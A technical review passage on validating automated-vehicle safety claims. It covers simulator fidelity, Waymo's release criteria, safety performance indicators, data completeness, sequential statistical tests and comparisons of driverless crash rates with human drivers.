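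Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a set distance of the real-world estimate, at a set confidence level. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 percent. The developer wants 95 percent confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this only to 91 percent. The simulator passes after the developer improves it and it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9 percent.

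The check works far less well for rare failures. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 20 times the braking car's pass mark. In 500 real conflicts, a car at the pass mark has a 61 percent chance of no late responses, and a car twice as bad still has a 37 percent chance. If either car had none, a simulator in which the car never responded late would match the result perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn about this problem and say that a developer also needs evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its makers built it. To show from real conflicts alone that the car meets the pass mark, the developer would need the 2,995 conflicts that the simulation was supposed to replace.

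The direction of the simulator's error also matters. If the simulator produces failures that never happen on the road, the developer wastes time, but if it misses failures that do happen, an unsafe car can pass.

### From the sample to the claim

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets out what a developer has to believe to get from test results to a claim about operation. The acceptance criterion concerns the probability that the system meets its safety requirement, with each possible input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows those weights exactly for a complex environment, so the developer measures a simpler quantity:

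measured failure rate = failures in the test set / inputs in the test set

This gives every input in the test set equal weight, so it approximates the real failure rate well only if the test set has about the same mix of inputs as the road.

Burton's model explains why a good measured rate can be misleading. Failures start with a cause, such as a gap in the training data, which leaves the trained network with an insufficiency. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition exposes it and the network produces an error. The error becomes a failure if later checks do not catch it and the system does something unsafe.

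Suppose the braking car's developer trained its detector on few pictures of people with umbrellas, so it detects them poorly. This matters only when it rains. If the radar cross-check also misses them, the car brakes late. If umbrellas appear in 1 percent of real conflicts and the car responds late in 30 percent of those, these cases alone produce three late responses per 1,000 conflicts, three times the pass mark. A representative sample of 2,995 conflicts would almost certainly reveal the problem, but a sample from a dry summer could contain no late responses.

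Burton groups the available evidence into four categories:

- Direct measurement of the failure rate, such as the count of late responses.
- Tests of particular weaknesses in the network, such as whether its errors cluster on certain people or increase with small changes to the image.
- Measures during operation, such as comparing the camera with the radar, along with the share of errors that they catch.
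- Measures during design, such as adding training data for a known weakness.

Testing the detector on umbrellas could expose the gap even if the road sample missed it, and data on the radar would show how often a missed pedestrian leads to late braking. A plausibility check can often filter out a false detection that appears in a single frame and vanishes, but noticing that the detector has missed somebody usually requires another sensor or algorithm. Burton therefore suggests accepting more false detections to reduce missed pedestrians. For a car that brakes automatically, the benefit also depends on how well the filter works, because false detections that get through can cause rear-end collisions.

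Burton acknowledges that the final inference still involves a "leap of faith", which the developer should make as small as possible. The model provides no way to measure that leap, but it helps an assessor look for missing steps, such as evidence that a weakness measured in a test leads to late braking.

### Waymo's release criteria

The robotaxi company Waymo combines many kinds of evidence in its release decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's twelve criteria and gives system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process-based criteria. The other labels in the last column follow from the wording of each criterion.

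| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and verified the resulting requirements | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible attacks are and how much harm they could do | Judgment |
| Verification and validation | Which requirements lack a passing test, and the risk this leaves | Process |
| Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injuries compared with a reference driver | Numerical |
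| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Numerical |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stopping, slowing and stranding | Numerical |
| Rules of the road | Scenario scores and rates of violations, plus a review of selected events | Numerical, with some judgment |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgment, informed by numbers |
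| High-severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could cause serious injury | Judgment, informed by numbers |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with all relevant bugs, rated by their worst plausible harm | Process |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and resolved remaining risks on time | Process |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet and can restrict or suspend the service | Process |

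Waymo has published the most detail about collision avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to react urgently. The reference driver is NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is already watching the conflict. No real driver is always this attentive. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model prevented 84 percent of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also gives the model the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, although a person would have to choose.

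Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict and by the other road user involved. In each group, it compares the car with the reference driver on the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events, which are collisions whose estimated probability of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 5 percent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, and 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In the 2022 version, the car had to do at least as well as the reference driver on both counts in every group. The 2025 criteria refer to minimum scores that vary between groups, but do not specify whether the car may do worse than the reference driver in any of them.

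The rule compares collision rates for whole groups of scenarios. Suppose the reference driver collides in 20 of a group's 200 scenarios and Waymo's car collides in 18. The car does better even if the reference driver would have avoided five of those 18 collisions. Requiring the car to outperform the reference driver in every scenario would be stricter, but Myers and Saigol warn that it could force developers to copy the reference driver's decisions. Waymo can also make the comparison harder by giving the reference driver a faster response time, as it does for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

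These scores cannot be converted into a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. It also avoids adding many scenarios that the reference driver easily passes. That makes the comparison more informative, but the tests could miss failures in situations that an attentive person would handle easily, as in the earlier case of the stationary lorry. Waymo relies on hazard analysis and simulated deployments to find such failures. To validate the simulator, Waymo checks that it reproduces the results of track tests. This is evidence that the simulator reproduces staged events, but it doesn't show that those events represent real traffic.

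Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently add up the risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way, and they propose considering the numerical and qualitative evidence together. Their objection to a single score is reasonable, because a total would need a probability for a successful cyberattack as well as for a collision, and good results on motorways could hide bad ones near pedestrians. Waymo still has to combine the evidence to make a decision, and it relies on its managers' judgment to do so. A steering committee reviews the results and recommends a decision, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

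The board can also approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, or introducing the software gradually in each city. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong decision, but capping mileage does not reduce the risk of each mile driven.

The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets for any of the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use and then on minimum benchmarks. That explains the lack of a common standard, but it is a weaker reason for a company not to publish the targets it already uses. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) also describes Waymo's methods but does not include the safety case.

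An outsider therefore cannot tell how close a release came to failing, whether strong results on one criterion outweighed weak results on another, or whether Waymo has relaxed a target over time. Crash rates after deployment can show how the cars performed, but not whether the evidence justified releasing them. Waymo says it sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which would prevent it from adjusting them to fit the results. An outsider would need dated records of the targets and scores to check this.

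## Designing indicators that can be measured in operation

After release, the developer has to check whether the assumptions behind the pass mark hold on real roads. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition of an SPI as a metric, backed by evidence, that developers compare with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case.

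Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, reads the definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI) strictly. Someone has to measure the metric, not just calculate it. Comparing it with the threshold must give a result of true or false, and a false result must disprove a particular claim. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, follow Koopman in insisting that a metric alone is not an SPI. "The fleet had four late responses in May" is only a metric. "At most ten late responses in 10,000 conflicts" is an SPI if the safety case claims that the car responds late no more than once in 1,000 conflicts.

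A violated SPI shows that its claim is false. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays true, for instance because the car never counted the pedestrians it failed to detect.

Companies often publish general performance figures instead. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 74 to 84 percent fewer automatic emergency-braking activations with its supervised driving system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That may be good news, but the figure has no threshold, so it would not disprove any safety claim if the reduction shrank to 50 percent. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman criticises another Tesla figure, miles driven before a major collision, partly because the "US average" it is compared with is for cars more than 12 years old.

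### From a claim to an indicator

To design an SPI, an engineer starts with a claim and lists the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption, the engineer asks what would happen on the road if it were false and which signal in the data would reveal that. Finally, the engineer chooses the exposure, the window (how much exposure each check covers) and the threshold.

The pedestrian-braking example needs at least three SPIs, because its pass mark depends on three factors:

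- **Conflicts per mile.** The claim is at most one conflict per 10,000 miles. It assumes that the cars drive on streets like those where the developer measured the rate, and leave pedestrians as much room. If the operator moves them to a nightlife district, conflicts become more frequent. The signal is a conflict, and the exposure is the distance driven with the system in control.
- **Late responses per conflict.** The claim is at most one in 1,000. It assumes that test conflicts were as hard as real ones and that the current software responds like the tested version. The signal is the time from when a pedestrian becomes visible to when the car starts braking. The exposure is the number of conflicts, because late responses per mile would also fall if the cars simply met fewer pedestrians.
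- **Serious injuries per late response.** The claim is at most one in ten. It assumes that impact speeds and the people involved resemble those in the original data. The car cannot record how badly somebody was hurt, so the signal has to come from police or hospital records. The exposure is the number of late responses.

In the table below, a car exactly at the limit would reach each threshold by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

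| Claim | Window | Events expected at the limit | SPI is false at | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 conflict per 10,000 miles | 1 million miles | 100 | 118 or more | Almost 100% |
| At most 1 late response per 1,000 conflicts | 10,000 conflicts | 10 | 16 or more | 84% |
| At most 1 serious injury per 10 late responses | 10 late responses | 1 | 4 or more | 12% |

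The second and third windows each correspond to about 100 million miles, which 2,000 cars would drive in a year at 50,000 miles each. Even over that distance, the third SPI would miss a doubling of the injury risk seven times out of eight.

The engineer therefore needs a faster check on the one-in-ten figure, and could use impact speed. Suppose 20 percent of the original late responses happened above 25 miles per hour, where 40 percent caused serious injury, compared with 2.5 percent at lower speeds. The average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. If half of late responses happened above 25 miles per hour, the average would be 0.21. The car records its speed in all 10,000 conflicts, so the engineer could detect a general shift towards faster conflicts long before the injury count changed noticeably. But an update that delayed only the responses at high speed would not change the speed of conflicts,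 so the engineer also has to track the speeds of the late responses.

UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, such as injuries. It also strongly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later data from lagging ones. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) similarly advises managers of chemical plants to reconsider the metrics if the leading ones improve greatly and the lagging ones do not.

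Software updates make it hard to collect enough data to fill a measurement window. UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them. If the 2,000-car fleet receives an update every month, each version covers about 830 conflicts, and a version performing exactly at the limit would produce less than one late response on average. The developer can combine data from different versions only with an argument that the updates did not affect how the car responds to pedestrians.

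### Which claims to monitor

A full safety case contains too many claims for each to have an SPI. Laxman and colleagues propose a way to choose among them, using a system that helps automated cars drive through construction zones. Their method has four steps:

1. Experts rate each lowest-level claim from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and rate their confidence in that judgement. A formula converts these ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.
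2. The engineers combine the values up to the top claim.
3. They examine any claim whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, here 0.2, by listing reasons to doubt it and looking for evidence against each doubt.
4. Where only field data can settle a doubt, they define an SPI.

One claim was that the car first detects an object early enough to avoid hitting it. The experts gave this claim a rating of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.6, which converts to 0.3 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.4 uncertainty. The claim's safety performance indicator (SPI) limits how often the time-to-collision at first detection is below a minimum. Two other SPIs limit how often a controller's output reaches its upper or lower bound, and a fourth covers emergency braking in situations that the system has not identified.

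The study shows how to derive an SPI from expert doubt, but not whether the resulting SPIs work. The SPIs' thresholds are placeholders, and Laxman and colleagues leave gathering field data to future work. The selection rule also misses claims that experts confidently but wrongly accept. Its formula defines uncertainty as one minus the expert's confidence, so these claims never reach the third step. A developer could reduce this risk by also giving an SPI to every claim whose failure would greatly increase the injury rate, however confident the experts are.

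### What the car can observe

Claims differ in how easily anyone can check them in service.

| Type of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Seen directly | The car rarely brakes hard | The car's own log |
| Inferred later | The car detects pedestrians in time | Replay of the recording |
| Invisible to the system | The car does not miss pedestrians entirely | Independent sensors, sampled human review, outside reports |
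| Not measurable in service | Tests exercised all of the code | Recalculation at each release, plus analysis of faults found in service |

The car can directly record its speed, hard braking and whether the automated system is in control. It can also record minimal-risk manoeuvres, in which it brings itself to a safe state because it cannot continue normally. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW uses these manoeuvres to monitor a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre across the fleet, and BMW can shut the system down on stretches of road where they cluster unexpectedly. The paper reports that the fleet is operating within expected norms but does not give the figures.

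Late detection takes more work to measure. Once the car has detected a pedestrian, software can trace that person back through the recording to find when they first became visible. *Failing to Learn*, a 2017 paper, extends this idea to missed objects in unlabelled video by looking for inconsistent detections. If the detector finds a person in neighbouring frames but not in the one between them, or in only one image of a stereo pair, it probably missed them in the other frame or image. The method would not catch someone whom the detector misses in every frame and both images.

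In simulation, even complete misses are easy to count, because the simulator contains the position of every object. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use this to monitor a detector of traffic cones that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each window of ten frames, with r good frames and s violations, the monitor calculates:

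belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Eight good frames and two violations give a belief of 0.67, with 0.17 each for disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then update the claim in the safety case so that good windows gradually raise confidence and violations lower it immediately. This gives more detail than a simple alarm, whereas *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report only whether the system has violated a constraint, not the probability of failure. Herd and Heinemann's confidence score is not a failure probability either, because they deliberately depart from the standard Bayesian update to penalise violations faster.

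Their monitor also counts a frame with no cones as good, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in the cone detector. Counting only frames with cones in range would fix this in simulation, but not on a real road, where the car would have no ground truth for the number of cones.

### Finding what the car missed

Independent sensors can expose some of these misses. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Assuming independent errors, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combined system fails 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole system to show this would take about 100,000 successful stops.

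At these estimated miss rates, one sensor would disagree with the other two about six times per 1,000 pedestrians. The developer could measure this rate in service and check it against the safety case. But suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 stands in fog so dense that all three sensors miss them. The system would then fail about ten times as often as estimated, but the rate of disagreement would barely change. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds that correlated errors reduce the amount of test data that redundant sensors save, even when the networks are trained to behave independently.

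People reviewing random samples of footage can find pedestrians whom every sensor missed, if those pedestrians are visible in the recording. Late responses are too rare to look for this way. At 25 miles per hour, a reviewer would watch 400 hours of driving for each conflict, and 400,000 hours for each late response if the car's rate of late responses was exactly at the limit. Pedestrians who are not in a conflict are far more common. If reviewers found 3,000 of them in random footage and the car had detected them all, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. This assumes that each pedestrian is an independent case, so 3,000 people in one crowd would not be enough. As with test frames, the choice of clips must not depend on the detector's output.

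Outside reports can reveal problems that the developer did not think to measure. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after reports of Teslas slowing down unexpectedly with adaptive cruise control on. Its closing summary lists 1,182, 25,731 and 3,547 incidents in separate categories. These add up to 30,460, but the total is 25,900 after removing duplicates.

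Outside reports also depend on someone noticing the problem. *Failing to Learn* points out that test drivers easily notice false detections, because the car often stops or swerves for no reason. A pedestrian who was never in danger cannot tell that a passing car failed to detect them. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the car detects everyone.

Structural coverage depends only on the developer's tests and the software version, so driving the car produces no new data on it. Herd and Heinemann distinguish indicators that update continuously from those that update after an event, such as a software release, or at long intervals. Developers can recalculate coverage at each release. Between releases, they can count the faults found in service that were in code the tests had executed. A high count would show that coverage was poor evidence of correct behaviour, but a low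 count could also mean that nobody had found the faults yet.

### Missing events and wrong mileage

Suppose the fleet has had 10,000 pedestrian conflicts and the log contains nine late responses. The limit for that many conflicts is ten, so the car seems to be doing slightly better than required. But if the log captures only 60 percent of late responses, the best estimate of the actual number is 9 / 0.6 = 15, which is 50 percent above the limit.

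The threshold also has to change. A car at the limit would have ten late responses, of which the log would record about six. To keep the risk of a chance breach below 5 percent, the developer should lower the threshold from 16 recorded events to 11. If it stayed at 16, the fleet would have about 27 late responses before the SPI became false. Nine recorded events are still below the corrected threshold, but the developer now has reason to investigate. Even with the corrected threshold, the missing data reduce the SPI's chance of detecting a doubled rate from 84 to 65 percent.

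The developer could estimate how complete the log is by staging 50 late responses on a track and counting how many reach the database. If 30 do, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 72 percent. Nine recorded events would then correspond to about 12 to 20 real ones, before allowing for chance variation in the number of events. A track test may overestimate completeness because it does not reproduce weak mobile signals or recorders damaged in crashes.

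The correction is harder if the log misses severe events more often than mild ones. Suppose the 15 late responses include eight below 25 miles per hour and seven above, and the log records seven of the slower ones but only two of the faster ones. The faster ones make up 22 percent of the logged responses, close to the 20 percent that the developer assumed, but 47 percent of all 15. Dividing the logged count by 0.6 corrects the total but not this share, so the developer has to estimate completeness separately for each speed range.

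Recording faults also happen in practice. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA planned to check whether any reports were still missing and whether those it had received contained all the available data.

Exposure can be wrong too. Suppose the log shows 110 conflicts in a million miles, but people drove 200,000 of those miles themselves, and all the logged conflicts happened while the system was in control. The apparent rate is 1.1 conflicts per 10,000 miles, but the rate with the system in control is nearly 1.4. Only the higher rate breaches the first SPI. In January 2023, Tesla revised its published crash rates for its Autopilot driver-assistance system after finding duplicate events, crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had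 deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage records.

### Keeping the definition fixed

An update can also change what the developer counts. If it raises the threshold for a late response from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the SPI improves even if the car behaves exactly as before. Storing the raw data lets the developer apply both definitions to the same conflicts and separate the effect of the new definition from any change in the car's behavior.

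In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a specified exposure. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The harm to avoid is running off the side of the runway. Several barriers are meant to stop an initial problem, such as obscured markings, from leading to that harm. One of them disengages the neural network when its estimate of the aircraft's position is unreliable.

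In their invented data, this barrier failed in eight of 32 flight tests, so it worked 75 percent of the time. They set its threshold at two failures in ten taxi operations. With so few operations, a barrier that performed exactly as in testing would exceed this threshold 47 percent of the time. The indicator would raise many false alarms unless the exposure was longer.

After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft drift further before disengaging the network, so that more aircraft can use the runway. Over the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original definition. Denney and Pai insist on keeping that definition, because a new one that matched the relaxed practice could make some of these failures disappear. They then update their estimates with Bayes' rule:

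| | Before deployment | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier works | 24 of 32 (75%) | 30 of 42 (71%) |
| Runway markings obscured | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Aircraft runs off the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The chance of running off the runway rises by 49 percent but stays in the same category of the risk table, so an engineer who checked only the category would miss the change. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the acceptable level. Engineers can detect this increase before any aircraft runs off the runway. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for the way people gradually relax safeguards and take the lack of accidents as evidence that nothing is wrong.

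The example also contains an exposure error. The update for obscured markings implies that the markings were visible in six of the ten operations. The barrier was not needed in those six, but the first row counts them as successes, which overstates its performance. Counting only the four operations that needed it gives 24 of 36, or 67 percent. Denney and Pai have built a prototype that calculates indicators from imported data and links them to the safety case. Its risk calculation uses only average values, without their uncertainty, so an estimate based on ten operations can look as firm as one based on 10,000.

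### Checking the indicators and getting the data

Ratiu and colleagues apply the logic of a safety case to the SPIs themselves. In their argument pattern, SPIs keep a safety case valid if developers define enough of them, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond effectively. They list eleven ways this could fail. For instance, the leading indicators may not predict losses, or engineers may not find the cause of a violation quickly enough.

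To detect such failures, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the other SPIs are working. One detects losses that occur without any earlier violation of a lower-level SPI. In the earlier example of the car that braked more abruptly, a serious rear-end collision after a timely response would trigger this meta-SPI, even though late responses had fallen by half. Another detects repeated violations of the same SPI that occur before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones. A third detects violations that continue after a fix.

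Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated the meta-SPIs. They also chose not to challenge the claim that the collection system is dependable, because they considered it less uncertain than the others. Tesla's data-collection problem suggests that the claim deserved more doubt. For the braking car, it would be useful to add a meta-SPI that measures the share of staged late responses that reach the database.

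Engineers have to plan which data to collect while they are still designing the car. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes a process for agreeing which components must supply which data. Safety engineers propose indicators based on the safety requirements, and specialists in each function propose others based on known faults, such as an overexposed camera image. Coordinators merge the proposals into one log, with a description, unit and possible range for each indicator. System architects then work out whether the hardware and software can deliver the data, without which an indicator is unavailable in operation.

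One example is the probability of missing a pedestrian at a crossing. The car cannot measure this directly, so specialists might suggest proxies such as the detector's own uncertainty, the weather or the time of day. These can show when a miss is more likely. But a detector can miss a pedestrian and still report low uncertainty, so a low value does not show that nobody was there.

Schubert and colleagues developed the process in autotech.agil, a German research project in which about 40 institutions worked on four automated prototypes. They report that clear roles helped because people had often not known what information others needed from them. They also report that the project specified working interfaces for various functions. Their evidence is their experience from this one project, and they did not compare the process with another way of working. They left the choice of thresholds out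 of scope, and their documentation tool could not formally link each interface to the requirement behind it. Without that link, an engineer who changes a camera's output may not realise that a safety claim depends on it.

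## Judging the claim against field data

Suppose the fleet of braking cars has driven 50 million miles and encountered about 5,000 pedestrian conflicts. The pass mark allows one late response per 1,000 conflicts, so a fleet exactly at the limit would have five late responses on average. The actual number varies by chance, so the developer has to work out which counts would be surprising for a fleet at the limit.

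### Confirmed, refuted or undecided

The number of late responses approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. The chance of zero or one is e^(−5) × (1 + 5), or 4.0 percent. The chance of two or fewer is already 12.5 percent. At the other end, the chance of ten or more is 3.2 percent, and of nine or more 6.8 percent. With a 5 percent limit on each kind of error, there are three possible verdicts:

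| Late responses in 5,000 conflicts | Chance if the fleet is exactly at the limit | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4.0% | Confirmed |
| 2 to 9 | 92.8% | Undecided |
| 10 or more | 3.2% | Refuted |

A single threshold leaves out the middle row. Under a rule of "at most five", four late responses would pass and six would fail, although the evidence is almost the same. The 95 percent interval for the true rate is 0.2 to 2.0 per 1,000 conflicts after four late responses and 0.4 to 2.6 after six. A safety performance indicator that turns false only at ten avoids this problem, but it would still be "true" after nine late responses, when the best estimate is nearly twice the limit.

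At this mileage, the data would neither confirm nor refute the claim for most fleets. The claim has a 29 percent chance of being confirmed for a fleet with half the permitted rate, and a 54 percent chance of being refuted for one with double the permitted rate. At 500 million miles, the undecided range narrows to between 39 and 62 late responses, roughly a quarter either side of the limit.

Confirming the late-response claim also does not settle the injury claim. A fleet at the tolerable injury rate would average 0.5 serious injuries in 50 million miles, with a 61 percent chance of none.

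### Looking more than once

These percentages hold only if the developer checks the data once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the developer checks after every 1,000 conflicts, and raises an alarm if the total number of late responses is so high that a fleet at the limit would reach it less than 5 percent of the time. The thresholds for the first five checks are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 late responses. The fifth check alone has a 3.2 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in the five checks is 6.5 percent. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is certain. Watching many indicators has a similar effect. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

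Sequential tests fix this by setting a stricter threshold that holds at every look. One version of Wald's test compares how likely the data are at double the permitted rate and at the permitted rate itself. After n conflicts with x late responses, the alarm sounds if:

2ˣ × e^(−n/1000) ≥ 20

For a fleet at the limit, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. The alarm is slower, though, because it takes 12 late responses in 5,000 conflicts instead of 10, and 19 in 10,000 instead of 16. A fleet with double the permitted rate would trigger it after about 90 million miles on average. A fleet 30 percent over the limit might never trigger it, so the developer has to choose what size of excess it most needs to detect.

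Confirming the claim requires the same protection. A matching test against half the permitted rate requires at least 5,990 conflicts, so a developer who wants to be free to stop at any time cannot confirm the claim with 5,000, even if none of them had a late response.

### Evidence from earlier software

All of this assumes a constant rate, which an update can change. Suppose earlier versions had 8 late responses in 20,000 conflicts, and the new version has 3 in its first 1,000. The pooled data, 11 in 21,000, confirm the claim. But the new version's own rate is three times the limit, although there is too little data for a verdict on that version.

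Insurers face the same choice when they set premiums. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk and pools the evidence only partially. In a simplified form of the model, written for cities, the weight on a city's own record is:

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

Here N is the number of events in that record and τ is how much the rates typically differ, on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the weight goes to the average of the other records. For the braking software, with τ set to 0.5, the new version's three late responses give its record a weight of 0.43. The combined estimate is 0.95 late responses per 1,000 conflicts, which is just within the limit, but a larger τ would put it over the limit. To choose τ, the developer needs data on how much past updates changed the rate,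 and a company that has released few updates can only guess.

Partial pooling predicted better than treating each city separately in a test on 648 Waymo crashes from four metropolitan areas. The pooled estimates gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and splitting the records by software version would leave even less data for each estimate. Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo's release reviews use data from earlier configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". Replaying recorded conflicts through the earlier and newer software is one way to check whether they do.

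### What a breach should trigger

If the fleet has 12 late responses in 5,000 conflicts, the developer first has to limit the harm, for instance by suspending part of the service. It then has to find the cause, because the right correction depends on it.

- **The system is at fault.** If ten of the 12 late responses happened with the sun low behind the pedestrian, the developer can improve the detector and keep the cars off the affected routes until it has.
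- **The threshold is wrong.** If only one late response in 20 causes a serious injury, instead of one in ten, the pass mark should have been one in 500. Twelve late responses would then be unremarkable.
- **The argument is wrong.** If the cars now work in a nightlife district and meet twice as many conflicts per mile, the original pass mark no longer keeps injuries within the tolerable rate. The developer has to change the claim, the streets or the software.

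Changing the threshold is the easiest correction to abuse. The absence of injuries in these 12 cases would not justify a change, because even if one late response in ten caused a serious injury, 12 late responses would cause none 28 percent of the time. The new threshold should come from evidence that the developer would have accepted before the breach.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, require the safety argument for an automated vehicle to be monitored and updated after deployment. They criticise writing the argument only once the other work is finished. An argument written that way may not show which assumption a breach has disproved. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid repeated reversals, and recording each decision for audit. Waiting makes sense for a noisy detector score, but less so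 for a failure that could kill someone.

### Two ways to update confidence

Herd and Heinemann's rule reacts faster to violations than an ordinary statistical update would. Adding a window with eight good frames and two violations to the cone detector's earlier test results in an ordinary update would lower the detector's 95.7 percent detection rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their rule first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window. If the share moved equals that disbelief, the window above would shift about a sixth of the belief.

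The rule was tested in a driving simulator. Belief in the claim dropped when the detector missed partly hidden cones, then recovered slowly. It rose steadily in a run without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night-time run. These results show that the rule behaves as designed, but not how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. The rule also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when a car spends several windows passing the same roadworks.

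*CUBICS* addresses a different weakness, the use of one failure rate for all conditions. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. If the system assigns only an 80 percent probability to the situation it was in, *CUBICS* adds 0.8 of the event to that situation's count and divides the rest among the others. It then weights the results by how often each situation occurs.

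In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. The second test used an object detector on labelled images from real roads:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
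| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. Weighting the situations gives the same average but about 21 times the stated uncertainty, partly because some situations have so little data. The method also depends on accurate labels for the conditions. When the researchers wrongly assigned clear-day results to fog, even a small share noticeably inflated the fog estimate.

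CUBICS is more useful for judging a numerical claim because it estimates a rate and shows where there is little evidence. The subjective-logic rule is better for prompting an investigation. The calculation for the 5,000 conflicts is still needed, because neither study sets a limit on how often its method gives a wrong verdict.

### Driverless crash rates

The largest public check on a safety claim of this kind compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Most of the studies making this comparison get their data on Waymo's crashes from reports filed under the Standing General Order, a US rule that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

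*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.1 million miles. The revised version gives 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Another version of the abstract gives 0.41. Over that mileage, the two rates imply about four and three crashes, a difference of roughly one. For a count of four, the 95 percent interval is 0.15 to 1.4 crashes per million miles, still well below the human rate.

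The follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes.

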